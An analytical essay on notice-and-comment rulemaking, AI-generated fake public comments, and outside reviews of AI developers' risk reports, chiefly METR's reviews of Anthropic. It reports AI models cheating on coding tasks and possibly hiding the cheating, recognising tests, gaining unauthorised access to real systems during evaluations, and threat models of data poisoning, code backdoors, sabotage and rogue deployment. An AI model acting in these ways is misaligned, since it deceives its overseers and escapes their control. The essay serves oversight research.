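Businesses write most of the comments on technical rules. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) examined forty labour and transport rules from four agencies and found that businesses had submitted over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Business comments also predicted the changes in the final rules better than other comments did. In a related study of forty rules and almost 1,500 comments, Susan Yackee had people code what each commenter wanted and how the rule changed. The rules tended to change in the direction commenters had asked for. Yackee cautions that such influence does not mean business has captured the agencies.

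*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found a larger imbalance across ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution. On average, industry submitted 35 comments per rule and public interest groups submitted 2.4. Public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. Before the EPA published each proposed rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency, and public interest groups had fewer than one.

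The EPA identified an average of 22 significant issues per rule in the comments and made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. The number of industry comments correlated with the number of weakening changes (r = 0.56) and accounted for about 31% of the variation in that number.

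These figures are rough. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the study assumed that weakening changes came from industry. Its student coders often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured the public interest groups, and they could not reliably separate large changes from small ones.

The direction of a change also does not show whether the commenter was right. If Striker's calculation was correct, the EPA should have raised its limit, and the study would have counted that as weakening the rule. *Comments That Count* (2026) comes closer to measuring quality. It examined public companies' letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about corporate governance, most of which favoured managers. The SEC was more likely to cite these letters than others, and more likely to make changes that matched them. But when it cited a company's letter and changed a rule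 in managers' favour, that company's shares tended to fall. Investors evidently did not think the successful comments had improved the rule.

Money seems to help commenters mainly by buying expertise. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a draft paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), analysed 264,709 comments on rules made after the 2008 financial crisis. When agencies explained their final rules, they were more likely to repeat wording from wealthier organisations' comments. Technical and legal sophistication accounted for much of this advantage, but campaign donations did not explain a significant share. Repeated wording is an imperfect measure of success, since an agency may repeat an argument to reject it.

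Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* found that agencies changed the text more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a substantive change. Agencies answered legal objections in detail but rarely changed policy because of them.

Comments can also affect which research an agency relies on. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* compared the text of comments on one major EPA rule with the research cited in the agency's analysis of the rule's effects. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on which research the EPA added or dropped, although a mention by a member of Congress does not make a study stronger evidence.

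A rule can change for reasons unrelated to comments, because agencies revise their own drafts and the White House reviews many rules before publication. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, counted individual commands instead of whole rules, and the commands that disappeared cannot all be attributed to comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules under White House review and found that rules changed more when more interest groups lobbied the reviewers.

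The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* blames the courts for part of the imbalance. Judges make agencies answer detailed comments, most of which come from regulated firms. But courts rarely hear such cases. Wagner reports in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that they reviewed only 8% of the ninety air pollution rules. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence agencies, but abolishing the duty to respond would let them ignore everyone else's comments too. Paying for experts to help poorer commenters would address the imbalance more directly.

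### Mass campaigns and AI-written comments

Sending the same objection thousands of times does little to change a technical rule, because the agency has to answer the argument only once. *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, part of Judge-Lord's study of public pressure campaigns, found little evidence that the campaigns make lobbying more successful. But they can change what an agency discusses. The study's conclusion reports that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice to a rule when they received large numbers of comments.

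Many comments submitted in mass campaigns are fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fakes, and one college student who supported net neutrality produced 7.7 million.

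Language models make fake comments harder to spot because every message can be different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a model that was primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. Before he withdrew them, they made up more than half of the comments the government had received. People who tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance.

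In a more recent case, the board of Southern California's regional air quality agency voted seven to five in June 2025 to reject its staff's proposal to phase out gas appliances. The Los Angeles Times, in an article republished by Government Technology, reported that more than 20,000 of the opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that most items on the agency's agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

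Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that agency staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, and at least three said they had not written. Three denials are too few to show how many of the 20,000 messages were fake, and a real person may use AI to write a sincere letter. It is also uncertain whether the messages decided the vote. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026). The board was probably easier to sway than a federal agency writing a technical rule, because its members were weighing public opinion as well as evidence.

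For technical rules, criticism that sounds expert may be a bigger problem than fake public opinion. AI can produce a long critique of a flood study or a valve test in minutes, and an agency that dismisses it unread risks losing in court if one of the points was sound. The same tools could help commenters who cannot afford an engineer. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that wealthy organisations succeed largely through expertise, AI could narrow their advantage by making expertise cheaper, although they can use it too.

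Agencies can also use AI to read the comments they receive. *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Cadmus, describes software that groups similar comments, detects mass campaigns and flags unusual technical arguments. The paper is a seller's description and does not test the software. In 2025 the British government reported that its own tool, Consult, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into almost the same themes as officials had. *SEC Rulemaking*, an academic study, used language models to analyse 84,826 comments, so the volume of comments is manageable.

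Software could sort 99% of the comments on the cement rule into the correct themes and still file Striker's calculation under "complaints about cost", so sorting accuracy is the wrong test for technical comments. An agency could measure the risk of missing a valid objection by hiding a few known ones among thousands of ordinary comments and counting how many reach an engineer.

### What a written comment can't do

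Commenters are good at finding errors in published work and supplying facts the agency lacks. For example, Striker recalculated a measurement, and the fisheries institute supplied a salt content. The agency also doesn't have to guess in advance who might know something useful.

But a commenter cannot question anyone. In the hearing on emergency core cooling, it took cross-examination to bring out the metallurgist Rittenhouse's criticisms.

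Commenters also usually get no second round. If the agency answers the cook by claiming that lentils are too rare to matter, she cannot send in sales figures and make it reply again. The judges in the smoked fish case recognised that a proceeding might never end if every reply entitled the other side to another. Their exceptions for trade secrets and national security limit public comment further, because much of the evidence about a frontier AI model falls under one or the other.

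### Comments on AI guidance and risk reports

In July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute published draft guidance for public comment on how developers should evaluate dual-use foundation models and prevent their misuse. These are general-purpose AI models that could also help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. After taking comments, the institute issued a second draft in January 2025, which added appendices on evaluating models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and more advice for developers who release their models openly. The second draft also put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do without it. For example, a model that repeats instructions from a library book may look dangerous in a test even though its marginal risk is small.

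The guidance was voluntary, so section 553 did not require this consultation. If the institute had ignored a sound objection to its evaluation methods, the commenter would have had no rule to challenge in court.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly a thousand participants could comment. Three drafts appeared, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final code in July 2025. Participants could therefore see how the drafters had responded to an objection and raise it again, which American commenters can seldom do.

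The code's second draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. Civil society groups objected, but the final code still left discrimination off its list of four mandatory risks. The drafters did not have to answer each comment, so outsiders can see that the text changed but can't tell whose comments led to the changes. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that AI developers had been invited to special workshops with the drafters while most other participants had far less access.

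Developers that publish risk reports on their own models usually hold no formal consultation, and criticism appears on blogs and social media instead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the company's 186-page report of August 2026 claim by claim. Anthropic argued that it would probably notice if its models repeatedly misbehaved inside the company. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 cases in which models under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, including three in which they hacked real websites. The company found these cases only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is strong, although Anthropic could answer that it monitors its models' everyday work more closely than its evaluations.

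Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's list of eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. The company wrote the list itself and then prepared for everything on it, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about dangers it did not think of. He agreed with several of the report's other claims and praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. But he found some claims hard to judge from outside, and Anthropic has no duty to answer him. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, a court could strike down an agency's rule if the agency left the point about the 141,006 cases unanswered.

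## External reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Anthropic doesn't have to answer critics like Mowshowitz, but since 2025 it has repeatedly asked the evaluation group METR to criticise its risk reports. METR sees non-public material, questions Anthropic's staff and publishes a verdict. In each of the five reviews it published between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed part of the company's case.

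### What a review has to cover

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, an external reviewer comments on whether a risk report contains adequate information, whether its analysis is rigorous, where the reviewer disagrees, what would reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are reasonable.

METR explained how it applies the first two in its review of the pilot report. Information is inadequate if the evidence is unclear, or if the company could easily have supplied more. Analysis lacks rigour if the reasoning doesn't support the claim, or if the company overstates the strength of its evidence. A reviewer who takes these subjects seriously will therefore look for undermining and undercutting defeaters, but doesn't have to write a counter-case or say whether the company should have released the model.

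METR reviewed the redactions by considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether its public reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any missing passage affected a point in dispute. Only two redactions in the pilot report mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay secret but asked for a public summary, which Anthropic added.

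The policy requires external review only when a report covers sufficiently capable models. When Anthropic adopted the third version of the policy in February 2026, it said its models did not yet require one. The early reviews were therefore voluntary, and Bowman and colleagues described the pilot as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic judges how capable its models are and can change the rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for automated AI research and new arrangements for reviewing risk reports.

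### The pilot report

The October 2025 pilot report covered Opus 4 and 4.1. In it, Anthropic described nine ways a misaligned model could set up a later catastrophe, including poisoning its successors' training data, hiding backdoors in code and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 added little risk through any of them.

METR received the full draft, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. It also had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, which had tested an early version of the model.

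METR then listed the assumptions it would have to make to accept the argument, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that training had never penalised the model for writing about scheming in its reasoning. Another was that METR knew about every tool or technique that made the model more capable. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so it could compare the two accounts. It managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

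One interview is a weak test, but the checklist revealed the staff's miscommunication about training. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. After METR asked for details, the company revised parts of the report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

METR classified an objection as critical if it would probably change the report's main conclusion. Its final review contains nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones.

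METR's first significant objection concerns hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a dangerous goal, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that concealment might not need a plan. Training could teach a model not to mention certain motives, much as a person can learn to avoid a subject without deciding to. METR argued that the pressure on the model's reasoning made this more plausible.

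The second is that Opus 4 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. The argument relied heavily on these tests. Anthropic thought it would see signs of evaluation awareness in the model's reasoning, but a model might be able to recognise a test without any written reasoning.

Anthropic had rated some kinds of sabotage as too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it had decided this. METR pointed out that the difficulty of poisoning training data depends on what precautions a company takes. A current model might be able to do it if the company took none.

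Some of METR's minor objections concern evidence that would have come out the same whether or not Anthropic's claim was true. During training, Opus 4 sometimes cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic penalised the cheating it caught. This could have taught the model to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic's evidence against hiding was that cheating in the code and mentions of cheating in the reasoning had declined at the same rate. It expected the mentions to decline faster if the model was learning to hide its cheating. METR saw no clear reason to expect that, so the result did little to show which of the two the model had learned.

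Anthropic also cited experiments in which auditors found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR was unsurprised that the auditors found them, because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. The experiments gave little evidence about whether the same auditors would notice a rare and subtle fault.

METR gave verdicts on sixteen claims. It agreed with fourteen and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because Opus 4 was not very capable and partly because of METR's own experience with earlier models.

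### Claude Opus 4.6

METR published its second review, of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, on 12 March 2026. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR could read five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not yet released.

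METR's main objection was now that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed. An assessment that misses some known problems has probably missed unknown ones too.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident.

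That reassurance was weaker than it seemed, because it depended on how thorough the search for incidents had been. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test in which the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Because this was an early version, METR's remark about the public release was still correct. But Anthropic did not identify the incident until August, so nobody could take it into account in March.

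### The research-automation survey

The third review, in May 2026, was much harsher. It covered one section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

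METR also found a mistake in the count. One person had left a question blank, and Anthropic had reported the blank as a "no".

The mistake would barely change the statistics. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers, chosen at random from a large staff, whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. The true share who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 20 had left the answer blank, the limit would rise to about 15%, so the small sample adds far more uncertainty than the missing answer. However, the missing answer might have been the one "maybe" in the group, and a reader of the summary would not have known that anyone had hesitated. Anyone with the raw responses could have caught the mistake, so an ordinary check should prevent it.

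METR's deeper objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked how AI could also contribute to the danger by speeding up researchers without replacing them. If AI doubled the speed of every researcher, a company would do two years' research in one.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which METR would probably have rejected if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

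After Anthropic proposed changes to the section, METR wrote an updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Its summary repeats that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and recommended the original to readers, as it had in March. For the pilot, METR had published only its review of the final draft, so readers could see how many objections Anthropic had addressed but not what most of them were.

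### Two reviews of one report

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as eight claims. It argued that its models probably could not do much harm without being noticed, that it knew of no misalignment likely to do great harm, and that safeguards would probably stop most of what it had missed. The analysis focused on Claude Mythos 5 and another model that Anthropic called only "Model 2".

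One of the eight claims was that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Anthropic supported it with four weaker claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained these models, and its alignment tests. It rated hidden misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

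Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each of the four kinds of evidence is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the odds that the model is aligned rise to 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. If all four would be misleading for the same reason, the odds are only 3 to 1 and the chance of misalignment is 25%. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, because the good record of earlier models presumably comes in part from tests that those models may also have recognised. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

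METR published its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called it relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

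The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a good argument for showing reviewers the unredacted text.

In the same report, Claude, Anthropic's own family of models, reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is very weak evidence that Claude is not misaligned.

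METR had far more information for the fifth review, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

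An early-warning threshold should be reached while there is still time to act, and it is useful only if the company notices when a model reaches it. If a company is unsure whether its model has reached the threshold, there may be no immediate danger, but the company shouldn't go on to develop much more capable models while it remains unsure. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is therefore more serious than their agreement about the risk in July might suggest.

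### Reviewing an argument and investigating a company

METR based its November verdict partly on its own study, which it published the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it showed overall. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

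METR had tried this approach on a larger scale in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The report covers rogue deployment, in which AI agents working inside a company escape its control and keep running. METR assessed the risk from 16 February to 16 March.

When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen the question, the threats and most of the evidence. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question and asked it of four companies at once. This avoids Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's list of threats. It also lets outsiders learn about companies that have never published a comparable argument.

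However, an investigation lacks one advantage of a review. In a review, the developer carries the burden of proof, so a gap in its argument counts against it. In an investigation, missing evidence only makes the investigator less certain. A company that keeps poor records of its incidents would do badly in a strict review, but an investigator might only report a wide range of uncertainty. The investigator is also making an argument, and can be as biased as anyone else.

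Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that investigation matters more at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do. She thinks they should publish as much of it as possible, so that other developers can copy good practices and readers can judge the investigator's work.

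Cotra's approximate example is METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but did not publish its code or prompts. She thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

METR's reviews of Anthropic were useful even when the company's claims were vague and therefore hard to refute. METR could still show that a survey was too small and that a claim about "complex" tasks did not define complexity. Such objections also help make claims precise enough to test. In November, METR could compare Anthropic's written position on the threshold with METR's own evidence, and this combination worked well. METR also had much better access than in October, however, so the combination may not be the only reason.

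Reviews of other developers have mostly dealt with narrower questions. METR gave OpenAI a similar checklist of assumptions when it evaluated GPT-5. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of the methods behind gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, and wanted outside experts to judge whether it had tried hard enough. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. A thorough outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming relied almost entirely on published documents.

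Anthropic is bringing in more reviewers. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access close to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. New organisations would help even if none were better than METR, because METR wrote all five reviews of Anthropic's reports and a sixth by METR would probably miss some of the same problems.

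### What the reviews changed

Outside review has changed what Anthropic writes. An earlier version of METR's pilot review contained 23 objections, six of them significant, and the published version contains 12. Anthropic probably resolved more than the difference of 11, because METR added some new objections during the review and settled others in conversation. Anthropic also revised its Opus 4.6 report and the section on automated research after METR criticised them.

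Correcting a risk report doesn't necessarily make the model safer. Anthropic could address the objection about "complex" tasks by adding a definition, but no rewording could resolve the problem of evaluation awareness, which METR raised in October 2025 and again in March 2026, and which Anthropic still listed as a limitation in August 2026. Objections that remain unresolved from one review to the next probably matter most, because they need new research.

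The reviews have also affected some of Anthropic's practices. In the pilot, METR recommended that the company avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning during training, and it found Anthropic's proposed steps for future models promising. But in August 2026 Mowshowitz was still commenting on disclosures that training had exposed the models' reasoning to grading, and "quite a lot" of it.

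METR also recommended in the pilot that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents, and share them with reviewers. Ten months later, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a batch that its earlier search had missed. The batch included the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found no other incident as serious.

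Anthropic itself found the incident because it had to hand over its records, which is the clearest practical benefit of any of the reviews. Nuclear licence applicants respond to a similar pressure when they fix their applications before anyone objects. Direct testing by outsiders has also been useful. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

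None of the five reviews is known to have delayed a release, and most came too late to do so. Opus 4 was already on sale when METR began work on the pilot. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks by the time of the March review and for about three months by the May one. The two autumn reviews assessed the situation as of July.

Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which their models misbehaved. No reviewer's objections have yet had a comparable effect, although the reviewers have also never told Anthropic that the risk was too high.

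### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR's verdicts are logically consistent, though they can look contradictory, especially the one in May. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a reviewer that rejects the argument may have its own reasons for believing the conclusion.

| Review | Main weakness in Anthropic's case | What helped to persuade METR anyway |
|---|---|---|
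| October 2025 | The model might hide its motives or recognise tests | Limited capabilities and experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | The alignment tests might miss misbehaviour | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | The staff survey showed very little | METR's own tests, and no public reports of automated research |
| October 2026 | The methods might not reveal a higher risk | Limited capabilities |
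| November 2026 | The models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | Extensive internal data |

Two of the reasons in the last column, from March and May, became available only because Anthropic had already released the model. If the pressure cooker's manufacturer tested its valve only with water and then sold 100,000 cookers without an accident, a reviewer could fairly conclude that the cooker is safe and that the tests were inadequate. But the customers would have run the decisive test without knowing it. Such evidence can't justify a release in advance, and it comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

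Limited capability is a better reason to call the risk low, since a company can measure capability before release, but models will not stay this limited. The risk can be treated as the chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it would if it could. Suppose a developer and a reviewer agree that the first chance is 1%. The developer trusts its alignment training and safeguards and puts the second chance at 1%, while the reviewer doesn't trust them and puts it at 40%. The total risk is then 0.01% by the developer's estimate and 0.4% by the reviewer's. Both might call that low, and the reviewer would publish an agreement with reservations.

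If a later model has an 80% chance of being capable enough, the developer's figure rises to 0.8% and the reviewer's to 32%. Neither has changed their mind about the safeguards, but the reservations in the first review are now the whole dispute. These numbers are invented, but METR's October verdict has the same structure. It relied on the models' limits, and METR doubted the parts of the argument that the conclusion would depend on once those limits were gone.

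A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is low" therefore leaves out METR's view of the argument, which is more useful to a developer that wants to know whether its next model will be safe. By the standard for safety cases, the May review was a successful challenge. Under a rule that required an adequate argument before release, Anthropic would have had to find better evidence or wait. Instead, it could revise the section while the model stayed on sale.

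## Independence: who pays, who sees the evidence, who may publish

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic gave it the documents and let it publish. Five reviews by one organisation are too few to show whether such an arrangement affects what a reviewer writes. Economists ran a much larger test in India by changing the terms under which private auditors measured pollution from hundreds of factories.

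### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater and sent the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), describe a two-year experiment with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received the same fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited about a fifth of the sites, chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.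 In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new terms, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

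The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. If emissions follow a normal distribution, a fall of that size takes a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. This effect is modest, but it came from changing the auditors' terms while the pollution limits stayed the same.

The lottery, the central pool and the repeat measurements were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The central pool might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could invent the numbers without measuring anything. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the engineers did come to repeat the measurements.

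The fall in emissions also depended on the regulator's power to order plants to close. Plant operators would have worried much less about a truthful report if nobody had been able to act on it.

### The same terms in AI reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic combine features of both systems.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic |
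| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody, as a rule | Engineers, at random sites | Nobody, as a rule |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |
| Who can act on the findings | The state regulator | The state regulator | Mainly Anthropic |

METR faces less financial pressure than Gujarat's old auditors did, because it takes no fee. But a developer can still withhold access. An auditor in Gujarat could find another factory, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and METR cannot assess a model properly without its developer's cooperation. The fear of losing access could therefore influence METR much as the fear of losing a fee influenced the auditors.

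Repeating some of the auditors' work is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If an auditor invents ten readings, engineers who revisit a random fifth of the sites have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of them. METR's pilot review gave verdicts on sixteen claims. A second team with the same documents could re-examine three of them, chosen at random after METR had finished so that METR would not know which three while it did the work.

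The comparison has limits because the second engineer can take a measurement from a chimney, while no instrument shows whether a model is hiding its motives, and two careful reviewers can disagree about it. A second team could catch carelessness and show how much the verdict depended on who was judging, but agreement between the teams would not prove them right. Paying reviewers for accuracy is even harder to copy, since it may never become clear which reviewer was accurate.

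### Veto, redaction and silent exit

The terms on which METR publishes have varied a good deal within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What a company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, published in May | Leave silently, or redact and anonymise its own non-public information | When redactions were highly relevant to the conclusions, in METR's judgement |
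| Review of the misalignment section, October | Veto the whole review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted a great deal, and which conclusions this affected |

The October review shows how little a veto can matter and why it is still a bad term to accept. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes, mostly to wording, after hearing from Anthropic, and changed none of their conclusions. They also published some very unflattering remarks about Anthropic's case. But readers who see only the reviews a company allowed cannot learn from them how it treats a review it dislikes. Reviewers who know about the veto may also choose milder words from the start, so the company never has to use it.

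In the four-company pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, however, it could leave METR's pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the pilot and dropped out. Suppose ten companies join a similar exercise, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave before the end. The public would read about eight companies, one with serious problems, and conclude that the rate is about 12% when it is really 30%.

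METR openly explained this term. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were also omitted without any note to the reader.

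Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a government or a customer would want to know which of the four companies monitors its AI agents worst, and METR had collected evidence from all four.

In November, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. That right mattered because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. In the companion review of Anthropic's own report, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers of either document at least know where the gaps are, which readers of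 the May report might not.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would also show others how to do it. If faster progress everywhere would be dangerous, this is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. But Anthropic had an interest in what was removed, and nobody outside the company had the power to decide whether each deletion was necessary.

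One difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report is hard to explain in this way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their accounts of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

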